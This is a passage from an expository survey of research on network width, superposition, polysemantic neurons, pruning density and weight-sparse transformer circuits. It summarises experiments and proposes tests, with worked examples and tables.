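A network could become dense on a digit task with few useful features by storing individual training images, since there are 55,000 of them. This probably explains little of the density that Schoots and colleagues measured in their digit networks, because they detected no overfitting and stopped training well before the networks fitted every image closely.

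### What an extra dimension is worth

Training favors filling added width only if each new dimension lowers the loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how much a new dimension can lower the loss in a version of the toy model that replaces ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. In this version, the features are equally important, and each is present with probability p.

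Without overlapping directions, the best weights lower the loss by an amount proportional to pm, where m is still the number of dimensions. With overlap and a power of q, they can lower it by an amount proportional to pm^q, provided that p is below about 1/m^q and there are more than m^q features. When q is 3, doubling m then makes the reduction roughly eight times as large, compared with twice as large without overlap.

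Overlap loses this advantage when features are common. Under a mild condition on the feature values, no weights can lower the loss by more than a constant times m, so if p stays fixed, overlap changes the reduction by at most a constant factor. The theorem describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how width affects the loss of the ReLU model when some features are more frequent than others. They distinguish weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them with overlaps. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features left out, so it depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, then in theory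 doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features and roughly halves each time the width doubles, for a wide range of frequency distributions.

In the toy model, strong weight decay led to weak superposition, while little decay, or a term that pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, led to strong superposition. Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, so if the same holds for their networks, their training conditions favoured strong superposition.

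Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so overlap is hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as a power of width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements of overlap come from the output layer, where tokens serve as features, and do not identify what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

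Sun and colleagues trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 300,000 to 50 million weights, and found that the best depth grew as the number of weights to the power of 0.46. Since the number of weights is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grows only to the power of about 0.27. A model with 100 times as many weights would be about 8 times as deep and 3.5 times as wide. If interference were the only limit, extra weights would be best used to make a model wider. The fit comes from one training recipe, but it suggests that extra weights help with more than representing more features, even where superposition is strong.

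### What the account predicts for a wider network

These papers measure features and losses, not effective density, so the prediction for widening is an inference. Suppose a task has 200 useful features, each neuron in use has about the same number of important connections to each neuron it is linked with, and a neuron with nothing left to represent contributes nothing. As long as features outnumber neurons, every neuron is in use and the density stays level. Beyond that, the network can give each feature its own neuron and leave the rest idle:

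| Neurons in the layer | Neurons in use | Share of starting density, weights from the input | Share of starting density, weights between two such layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 800 | 200 | 25% | 6% |

The account predicts that the exponent β, which describes how fast the core grows with the total number of weights, is 1 up to a width of 200 and 0 after that. The null hypothesis would therefore hold only for networks wider than 200.

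The toy model gives some support for the level stretch. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as many features remained unlearned.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, followed the process further, with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present in an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with substantial directions and one with almost none, although nothing distinguished them in the data. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. This width grows roughly as

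m* ∼ E log(n / E)

where E is the average number of features present. With the values above, E log(n/E) is about 265, which has to be multiplied by a constant of order one. So the network represents every feature at a width of a few hundred, far below 10,000.

Above the critical width, the loss still falls as the width m grows, in proportion to 1/m, because the feature directions overlap less. If n features share the space as evenly as possible, each gets m/n of a dimension. With 10,000 features, that is a tenth of a dimension at a width of 1,000, a fifth at 2,000, and a whole dimension only at 10,000. The density should therefore stay level until neurons outnumber features, even though the network already represents every feature at a smaller width.

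### Comparison with the measured densities

The digit networks of Schoots and colleagues do not show this pattern. Their density fell steadily as they widened, whereas the account predicts a level stretch, a steep fall, or one followed by the other. Between neighbouring widths, β was 0.80, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.84, so it was never close to 1 or 0 and never dropped sharply.

The account also requires a surprising number of features. If every neuron in the widest digit network was full, its first inner layer needed at least 1,500 useful features, although its input was only 784 pixels. This is possible because features can be nonlinear functions of the pixels. The narrowest network, with 30 and 10 neurons, reached the same loss of 0.2. It could have held many overlapping features, but any additional features or smaller overlaps in the widest network did not give that network a lower loss when training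 stopped.

Photographs should have more useful features than digits, and some of the results for them fit the superposition explanation better. The ResNet's density hardly changed with width, though that result is less certain. The convolutional network's density stayed level from half to twice the default width when trained with Adagrad, but fell by about a third over the same range when trained with Adam on the same photographs. The number of useful features in the task cannot explain that difference, although the network may have learned a different number of them with each optimiser.

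A level density would not be strong evidence for superposition, because untrained networks, which have learned no features, should have one too.

The steady fall in density in the digit networks could still fit superposition if some features matter much more than others. A wide network might use its extra neurons to represent rare features that affect only a few images. Pruning could remove many of these neurons before accuracy fell by 5%, so the measured density would decline gradually even though there were enough features for every neuron. Guo and colleagues found that unequal frequencies raise the critical width, which also makes an early, sharp drop in density less likely. Measuring density at several tolerances would test this explanation. If it is correct, density should fall more slowly with width when the tolerance is stricter.

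### Nobody knows how many features a real network has

The main weakness of the superposition account is that researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, so they can't check whether the features outnumber the neurons. They could attribute a level density to having more features than neurons, a falling density to having fewer, and a gradual decline to having many unimportant features. Unless they establish the number of features independently of the density, the account can fit almost any result.

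This problem doesn't arise in the toy model, because its features are known by construction. For real data, Elhage and colleagues often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance approaches zero. On that view, a network could be wide enough to give any particular feature its own neuron, but never wide enough to do so for all of them. They leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough network, affect a constant share of the features, or increase.

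Polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for its features (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025), so finding them doesn't show that superposition explains a dense solution. Sun and colleagues use a measure that requires no list of features. It combines how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs with how much the responses to different inputs overlap. When language models had the same number of weights but different shapes, those with a lower value had lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95 at sizes of 10 million weights and above. At 1 million and 1.6 million weights, the correlations were slightly negative. Sun and colleagues stress that the measure does not count features, and a high value can reflect strong responses as well as overlapping ones.

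A more direct test would use a task with a known number of features and vary the network's width above and below that number. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input feature. Without superposition, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. In a network with 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were always present, and many features when each was present 0.1% of the time.

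Researchers could train such networks on 100 rare features, with between 50 and 800 neurons, and then prune them. Small starting weights would keep idle neurons from adding large random weights to the core. If superposition causes the density, the density should stay roughly level up to 200 neurons and then halve each time the number of neurons doubles. Below 200 neurons, making the features more common should also make the weights sparser, because fewer features would share each neuron.

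## Testing what wider networks do with neurons they do not need

Features have to share neurons, in superposition, only when they outnumber the neurons. Once a layer has more neurons than it needs, training could leave the extra ones idle, and the core would stop growing. Training could also make the extra neurons copies of others, use them to compute a different function, or let each neuron handle fewer features. These outcomes affect the size of the core in different ways.

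### Idle neurons and copies

Casper and colleagues found that extra neurons tended to be removable in networks with Glorot starting weights and redundant in networks with He starting weights, which are larger. They trained AlexNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. As width increased, the Glorot networks tolerated losing a larger share of their neurons at random, and the neurons in their last convolutional layer became only slightly more correlated. In the He networks, this tolerance rose much less, but the neurons became much more correlated. Accuracy did not fall with width in either case.

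This could help explain why Schoots and colleagues measured higher densities with He weights, and why the gap grew with width. Near-copies add to the core because pruning can't merge them. But larger starting weights don't always produce more copies. In networks with one inner layer and 10,000 random inputs, Casper and colleagues found the most redundancy with the smallest starting weights.

### Whether wider networks compute different functions

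A wide network might also have a larger core because it computes a different function that requires more weights. To test this, Schoots and colleagues recorded which of the 5,000 validation images each network classified correctly, as a list of ones and zeros. They then plotted the lists as points on a flat map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar lists close together. The map included networks from 10 sets of starting weights, all trained on the same split of the data.

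The widest fully connected networks formed a cluster, while the narrowest were scattered. For the convolutional networks trained with Adam, the researchers mapped only the three smallest widths and found no clear pattern. They conclude that different functions may contribute to the larger cores of the fully connected networks, and tentatively conclude that different functions do not contribute in the convolutional networks.

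The lists don't record which wrong answer a network gave, so a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 and one that mistakes it for a 7 both get a zero. All the fully connected networks were more than 90% accurate, so each made fewer than 500 errors, and any two lists had to differ in fewer than 1,000 places. Validation images also resemble the training images, so networks that agree on them may still disagree on unusual inputs.

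The cluster also has a simpler explanation. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that random starting weights make a network's outputs vary from run to run, and that this variance is inversely proportional to width. Two wide networks should therefore resemble each other more than two narrow ones, even if networks of both widths compute the same function on average.

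Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes this random variation. The averaged networks still performed worse than a single wide network, so width also makes a systematic difference. That difference was small on simple tasks. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, networks of realistic widths agreed on individual test images throughout training. They differed more on ImageNet and language modelling.

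If the digit networks behave the same way, differences in the functions they learn can't explain why the core keeps growing at the largest widths. The comparison is imperfect because the paper's networks learned features at every width, whereas the widest digit networks may have been closer to the kernel regime.

Even a clear difference between the functions would not prove that the wide network's function requires more weights. One way to test this would be distillation, which means training a narrow network to imitate the wide one. If the narrow network could reproduce the wide one's answers, including its errors, the wide network's function would not explain its larger core. Schoots and colleagues did not use distillation because it estimates a function's complexity, and they wanted to measure the size of the network's own implementation.

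### Information the task does not require

Two networks can give the same answers while their neurons carry different amounts of information about the input. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained convolutional networks on MNIST with either 20 or 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. Both networks reached 99.0% accuracy and grouped images of the same digit together, but the wide layer also separated styles of writing, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. On CIFAR-10, a wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although it was no more accurate than a narrow one.

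To check whether this information was useful, the researchers trained fully connected networks to detect how far a digit had moved sideways, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer to name the digit. They gave the narrower networks more layers to keep the total number of weights roughly constant. Wider networks detected the shift about as accurately as narrower ones but named the digit much more accurately. Part of this improvement came from removing a bottleneck, since a layer narrower than the 784 pixels can lose information. Beyond that width, accuracy at naming the digit rose more gradually.

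A wide layer can carry extra information without having learned it, because random ReLU neurons also preserve much of their input. Comparing a trained layer with an untrained one of the same width would show whether the information was learned. The effect on the core is also uncertain. Weights that carry only the extra information don't count towards the core, because pruning can remove them without lowering accuracy on the original task, but weights that also carry information the task requires do count. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found that the activity of wide layers was not sparse and that information seemed to be distributed across all the neurons, which makes it more plausible that the same weights carry both.

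In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska (2025) found a related effect in adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network. After this training, networks with ample capacity could represent more features on simple tasks, but networks represented fewer when the task was complex or capacity was limited. So how a network uses spare capacity also depends on what the training rewards.

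### Whether neurons become cleaner

Schoots and colleagues also considered whether wider networks use their extra neurons to separate features, so that fewer neurons are polysemantic. Whether this enlarges the core depends on how many inputs the features share. Suppose a neuron responds to two features and uses ten different inputs for each. Two separate neurons would still need only 20 input weights in total. But if both features depend on the same 20 inputs, the separate neurons would need 40. Features of handwritten digits probably share many pixels, so separating them could enlarge the core until each feature had its own neuron.

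In Park's small digit networks, class selectivity usually rose with width, but a selective neuron can still respond to several features. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) instead compared neurons with concepts that people labelled in images. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units changed accuracy by about half a percentage point, but the wider layer detected many more distinct concepts.

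This result is about the whole layer, so a larger number of detectors doesn't show that the typical neuron has become cleaner. If 30% of the units detected a concept at both widths, the number of detectors would still rise from about 77 to 230, and they would probably cover more concepts.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari found the opposite for individual neurons. They generated images that strongly activated randomly chosen neurons, and the images for the narrow digit network looked more like digits than those for the wide one. The wide network didn't seem to have even a small subset of neurons that produced clear digits. But images generated for combinations of its neurons did show recognisable digits, so the network had learned these features without matching them to single neurons.

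Casper and colleagues tested a similar idea, that unnecessary neurons might make wide networks harder to interpret. For eight units per layer, they generated the image that activated each unit most strongly and calculated its total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. They treated smoother images as more interpretable. They compared ResNet18s at a quarter of the default width and at four times the default, and Inception-v3s at a quarter of the default width and at full width.

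They analysed both the images and their Fourier transforms, which describe an image by its patterns of different sizes. Across the 16 layers or blocks, with a threshold of 2.5% in each direction, the tests gave these results:

| Form of the images | Smoother in the narrow network | No significant difference | Smoother in the wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Fourier transforms | 2 | 12 | 2 |

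If width had no effect, each row would have fewer than one significant result on average. Width therefore seems to matter in some layers, but the direction of its effect varies. The pixel results tend to favour the narrow networks, while the Fourier transform results do not. Smoothness is also a weak measure of interpretability, because a smooth image can still be meaningless to a person.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgments instead. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine image models. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

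The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and one of the smallest. The closest comparison of width, between ResNet-50 and the wider-layered WideResNet-50, also showed no practically relevant difference. The results did not support Zimmermann and colleagues' idea that larger models might have cleaner units because they need superposition less.

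The test doesn't count how many features a unit responds to, though. If a unit responds to cats and cars, and the example images include both, a participant can correctly choose a new image of a car. The score could therefore stay the same even if wider networks had fewer polysemantic neurons. To address their question more directly, Schoots and colleagues suggest finding the circuit for each class and measuring whether the circuits overlap less in wider networks.

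### Features that share a neuron by accident

Even with enough neurons for every feature, random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied a network much like the toy model of superposition, with n features and m neurons:

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Row Wᵢ of the matrix W holds the weights between feature i and the m neurons. Each training input has exactly one feature set to 1, and the network has to reproduce it. The loss also includes λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which penalises activity in the inner layer.

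At first, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. If interference between features is ignored, the size of each nonzero weight changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) |Wᵢₖ| − λ

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the row and Wᵢₖ is the weight to neuron k. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. For example, let λ be 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² be 0.9. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the row gets closer to length 1, the first term weakens and more weights start to shrink. Eventually, each feature is left with one large weight, usually to the neuron that had the strongest connection at the start.

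Two features collide if they have the same strongest neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and this interference pushes the weaker one off the neuron. If the weights are +1 and −1, each feature gives the other a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. The network then makes no errors on its training inputs, so training doesn't separate the two features.

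The expected number of collisions follows from a short calculation. The second feature of any pair has a 1 in m chance of having the same strongest neuron as the first, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

About half have opposite signs and survive, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formulas give:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
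|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

Collisions are common for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Lecomte et al. trained networks with n = 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons was close to n²/(4m), where m is the number of neurons. By this formula, a network with 256 features needs about 64 times as many neurons as features before the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls to one.

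One objection is that the features never occur together in the training data. If two features with weights of +1 and −1 are both present, they cancel out and the network outputs neither. Training on such inputs would push the network to separate them, and might remove most of the polysemantic neurons. The reply is that unrelated features seldom occur together in real data. The experiment does not show how often they must occur together before training separates them.

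Another objection is that the experiment uses the penalty, so it doesn't describe training without explicit regularisation. But the penalty makes it meaningful to count a neuron's features in this model. Without it, as in the toy model of superposition, nothing would make features line up with neurons, and every neuron would respond to many of them. Lecomte et al. later found that noise in the neurons' activity can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

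Accidental sharing doesn't explain dense solutions. In this model, each feature ends with one large weight, so W has about 256 nonzero entries whether the network has 256 neurons or 4,096. The core stays the same size, as the null hypothesis predicts, and collisions leave more neurons idle than if every feature had its own. If accidents cause polysemanticity, the number of polysemantic neurons should halve each time the width doubles, whereas if only a shortage of neurons causes it, they should disappear once neurons outnumber features.

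### Counting the possible solutions

Dense solutions might also be common because there are more of them. If a network has 100 weights, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 to keep, but only about 10¹³ ways to choose 10. A subset chosen uniformly at random keeps between 40 and 60 weights about 96% of the time.

In larger networks, the subsets are even more concentrated around one half. With 10,000 weights, about 96% of subsets keep between 49% and 51% of the weights. If training picked working subsets at random, and subsets of every size were equally likely to work, the effective density would be about 50% at any width, and the core would grow in proportion to the network. Schoots and colleagues measured densities between 29% and 78%, which mostly fell with width. The counting argument fits their growing cores better than the null hypothesis does, but it does not fit the falling densities.

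The argument also depends on what share of subsets solves the task at each size. If one in 10²⁰ subsets of 50 weights solved it, there would be about 10⁹ solutions of that size. If one in 1,000 subsets of 10 weights did, there would be about 10¹⁰, so sparse solutions would outnumber dense ones. These rates are not realistic, because larger subsets contain more possible computations, but we can't rule them out from the number of subsets alone.

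The best evidence on what wider networks do with unneeded neurons comes from work on the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. Mathematicians have proved this under certain assumptions. Ramanujan and colleagues used the edge-popup algorithm to find such subnetworks for CIFAR-10, and the best of them kept about half of the weights.

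Schoots and colleagues point out that these experiments show which subnetwork sizes can work, but not how often subnetworks of each size do. Ramanujan and colleagues reported the best subnetworks they found at each size, and their search algorithm may have its own inductive bias. To measure how common working subnetworks are, researchers would have to sample subnetworks of each size at random and count how many work, but in a large network they may be too rare to find this way.

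*Superposition Without Compression* (Butterworth, 2025) makes a similar argument about what neurons represent. It suggests that entangled solutions fill most of the space of low-loss parameter settings, and that solutions with one feature per neuron fill only a tiny part of it. Polysemantic neurons would then be the default even in a network with plenty of capacity. Butterworth supports this with a toy example, extends it to larger networks only as a hypothesis, and describes the note as "very rough Sunday musings".

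For example, in a linear layer with two neurons and two features whose directions are at right angles, rotating both directions together by any angle preserves all the information. But each neuron responds almost purely to one feature only when the angle is near 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If "near" means within one degree, that is about 2% of all rotations.

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that the note treats superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and the example supports his objection. The rotated directions don't overlap, so none of these solutions has superposition, even though almost all have polysemantic neurons. Butterworth accepted the correction. The count changes if the neurons use ReLU, because a rotation can then change what the layer can pass on.

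### Why the most common solution may not be the one training finds

Training starts from particular weights and follows the gradient, so its usual result can be a kind of solution that is rare among all those that fit the data. In the two-weight problem from the first section, only two of the infinitely many exact fits contain a zero, yet gradient descent ended very close to one of them when each weight was written as a product of two numbers.

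Larger networks can also reach the same behaviour in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained with SGD to networks evolved through an open-ended search. Both produced the same image, but the neurons of the SGD networks were much more disorganised. Because the outputs matched, the difference had to come from how each search reached them.

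The order in which a network learns can also matter. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in the last inner layer. When the researchers taught the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

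The hard property had almost no influence on the two directions in which activity varied most. A redundancy count based on variation could therefore miss it, even though half of the network's task depended on it.

### Choosing monosemantic solutions without raising the loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested directly whether the training procedure can select clean neurons from among equally good solutions. Their data had 512 features, each present in 1 of every 64 inputs on average. A fixed random projection compressed them into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original features. In the main experiments, the network had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

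To score a neuron, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that outputs 0.9 for one feature and 0.1 for another scores 0.9. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the remaining 4 had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

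The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive when its input is weak. This is useful because squeezing 512 features into 64 numbers makes them overlap. In a neuron that detects one feature, a typical other feature at full strength raises or lowers the input sum by about 0.125. A bias of −0.2 would keep the neuron inactive in that case but still let it respond to its own feature.

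Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. No neurons were active at first, so the gradient was zero. They slowly decayed the biases towards zero, which activated the neurons, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks at every learning rate they tried then became highly monosemantic, with slightly lower losses than before. The loss function was the same at the end, so the starting biases must have affected which solution training reached.

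The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons, with 512 features | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a bias near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Monosemantic solutions were therefore at least as good when neurons were plentiful. Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic neurons, but their share peaked at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks, where the number of monosemantic neurons was still growing after the loss had levelled off.

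Even the cleanest networks kept some polysemantic neurons: 33 with 32 input numbers, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. These neurons mainly adjusted how confident the network was in its outputs, a purpose unrelated to a shortage of neurons. Other neurons had small weights and contributed little. Magnitude pruning would remove those early, which is how a core could stop growing once a network has enough neurons.

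The method worked less reliably on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss there, but producing them required a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases in addition to a negative starting bias. On the original task, the advantage disappeared when features were common. Once an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input values, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

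These experiments selected clean neurons, not sparse weights. Each of the 64 inputs mixes many features, so a neuron has to combine many inputs to isolate one feature. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by giving them only a fixed, random subset of the possible connections. Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably, and dense layers performed better with the same amount of computation.

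## Training networks to be sparse, and what it costs

Jermyn and colleagues chose at random which connections their sparse layers could have. A less restrictive approach limits only the number of connections and selects the useful ones during training. Gao and colleagues trained language models this way. Their models are much sparser than ordinarily trained ones but need far more computation to reach the same loss.

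### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues used transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and trained them on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the weights with the largest magnitudes stay and the rest become zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

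The fraction starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

A zero weight can become nonzero again if its magnitude exceeds that of one of the weights being kept. Suppose a matrix has four weights and can keep two, which are currently 0.50 and 0.03. If AdamW changes the four weights to 0.49, 0.02, −0.04 and 0.01, the matrix keeps 0.49 and −0.04. The zero weight has to grow enough in a single step, because otherwise it is reset to zero.

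Sparser models required higher learning rates, so the researchers raised the rate as the number of nonzero weights fell. Without this change, gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights had no benefit. They also let every neuron keep at least four nonzero weights to reduce the number of dead neurons (those that are never active), although this made the loss slightly worse.

The models are sparse except for one dense table, which adjusts the prediction for the next token based on the current token. The table is there so that the sparse weights don't have to store how often each pair of tokens occurs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries.

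The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so a model can become wider without having more of them. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in a sparse model has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

### Twenty tasks in Python

To find out whether these models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or "+=" if it is a string.

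For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The search learns which units to keep and holds the rest constant. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining units, and the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models is a difference in this number.

Counting connections somewhat favours the sparse model. If a circuit has 20 neurons in each of two adjacent layers, a dense model has 400 connections between them. A sparse model in which each neuron in the first layer connects to only two in the second has 40. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from fewer connections per unit rather than fewer units.

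### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit that picks the closing quotation mark is small enough to describe in full. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is a channel. The circuit works in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string puts different values in the channels depending on whether it has a single or double quotation mark.
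2. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to double marks and another to single marks. They write to two more channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later attention layer, the last token attends to earlier tokens where the "either kind" channel is positive. This picks out the opening mark, and the layer copies the value that indicates its type.
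4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But a nested list with two among 60 tokens gives only 0.03, less than the flat list. They therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also use some kind of average.

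This circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. In circuits for more complex tasks, many concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit that solves a task may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

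Drori then tested the search method on a nonsense task. The model had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same phrase with Rita's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that got more than 95% of these right, although nothing in the model's training should have taught it such a rule. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

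Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used to search for circuits, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits almost always failed on these same-gender sentences, which means they used the second name.

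The search can therefore create a solution that the model doesn't use, much as edge-popup can find working subnetworks in a network with random weights. Drori attributes this problem to the search method rather than to sparse training. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit severely damages performance, but that does not establish that the circuit works the same way inside the full model. It is unknown whether the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter search.

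Drori also set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set each one to its average activity. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 units even for the pronoun task.

### Explaining weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and asked when each weight matters. Their test has four steps:

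1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change.
2. Give the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. An example is "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply.
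4. Choose the best rule and test it on new text.

If L is the loss of the full model and D is how much removing the weight raises it, the share of the damage repaired is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − L) / D

A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text. For the "import" or "from" rule, the two repair figures were 100% and 0%.

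The strictest version of the test uses ten separate pieces of new text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. The shares of nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Rule tested on the original text | Rule tested on new text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
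| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, and they differed by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test. The order of the four models stayed the same, so the comparison is more reliable than any single rate.

Part of the difference comes from how much each weight matters. In the sparse models, a fair number of weights each raised the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, and about a quarter of these passed the strictest test. Hardly any weights in the dense models had such a large effect, as one would expect if dense models spread their computation over many weights. The small effects also make the dense models' weights harder to test, because there is little damage for a rule to explain.

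Most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed too. The rules depend on only a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't describe a weight that matters only when a sentence is about a person, for example. They also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of weights in these models have explanations, but that majority includes the zeros, which are about 98% to 99% of the total.

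Looking at weights can still reveal details that are not visible in a neuron's overall activity. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### The price in loss and computation

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both circuit size and loss. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

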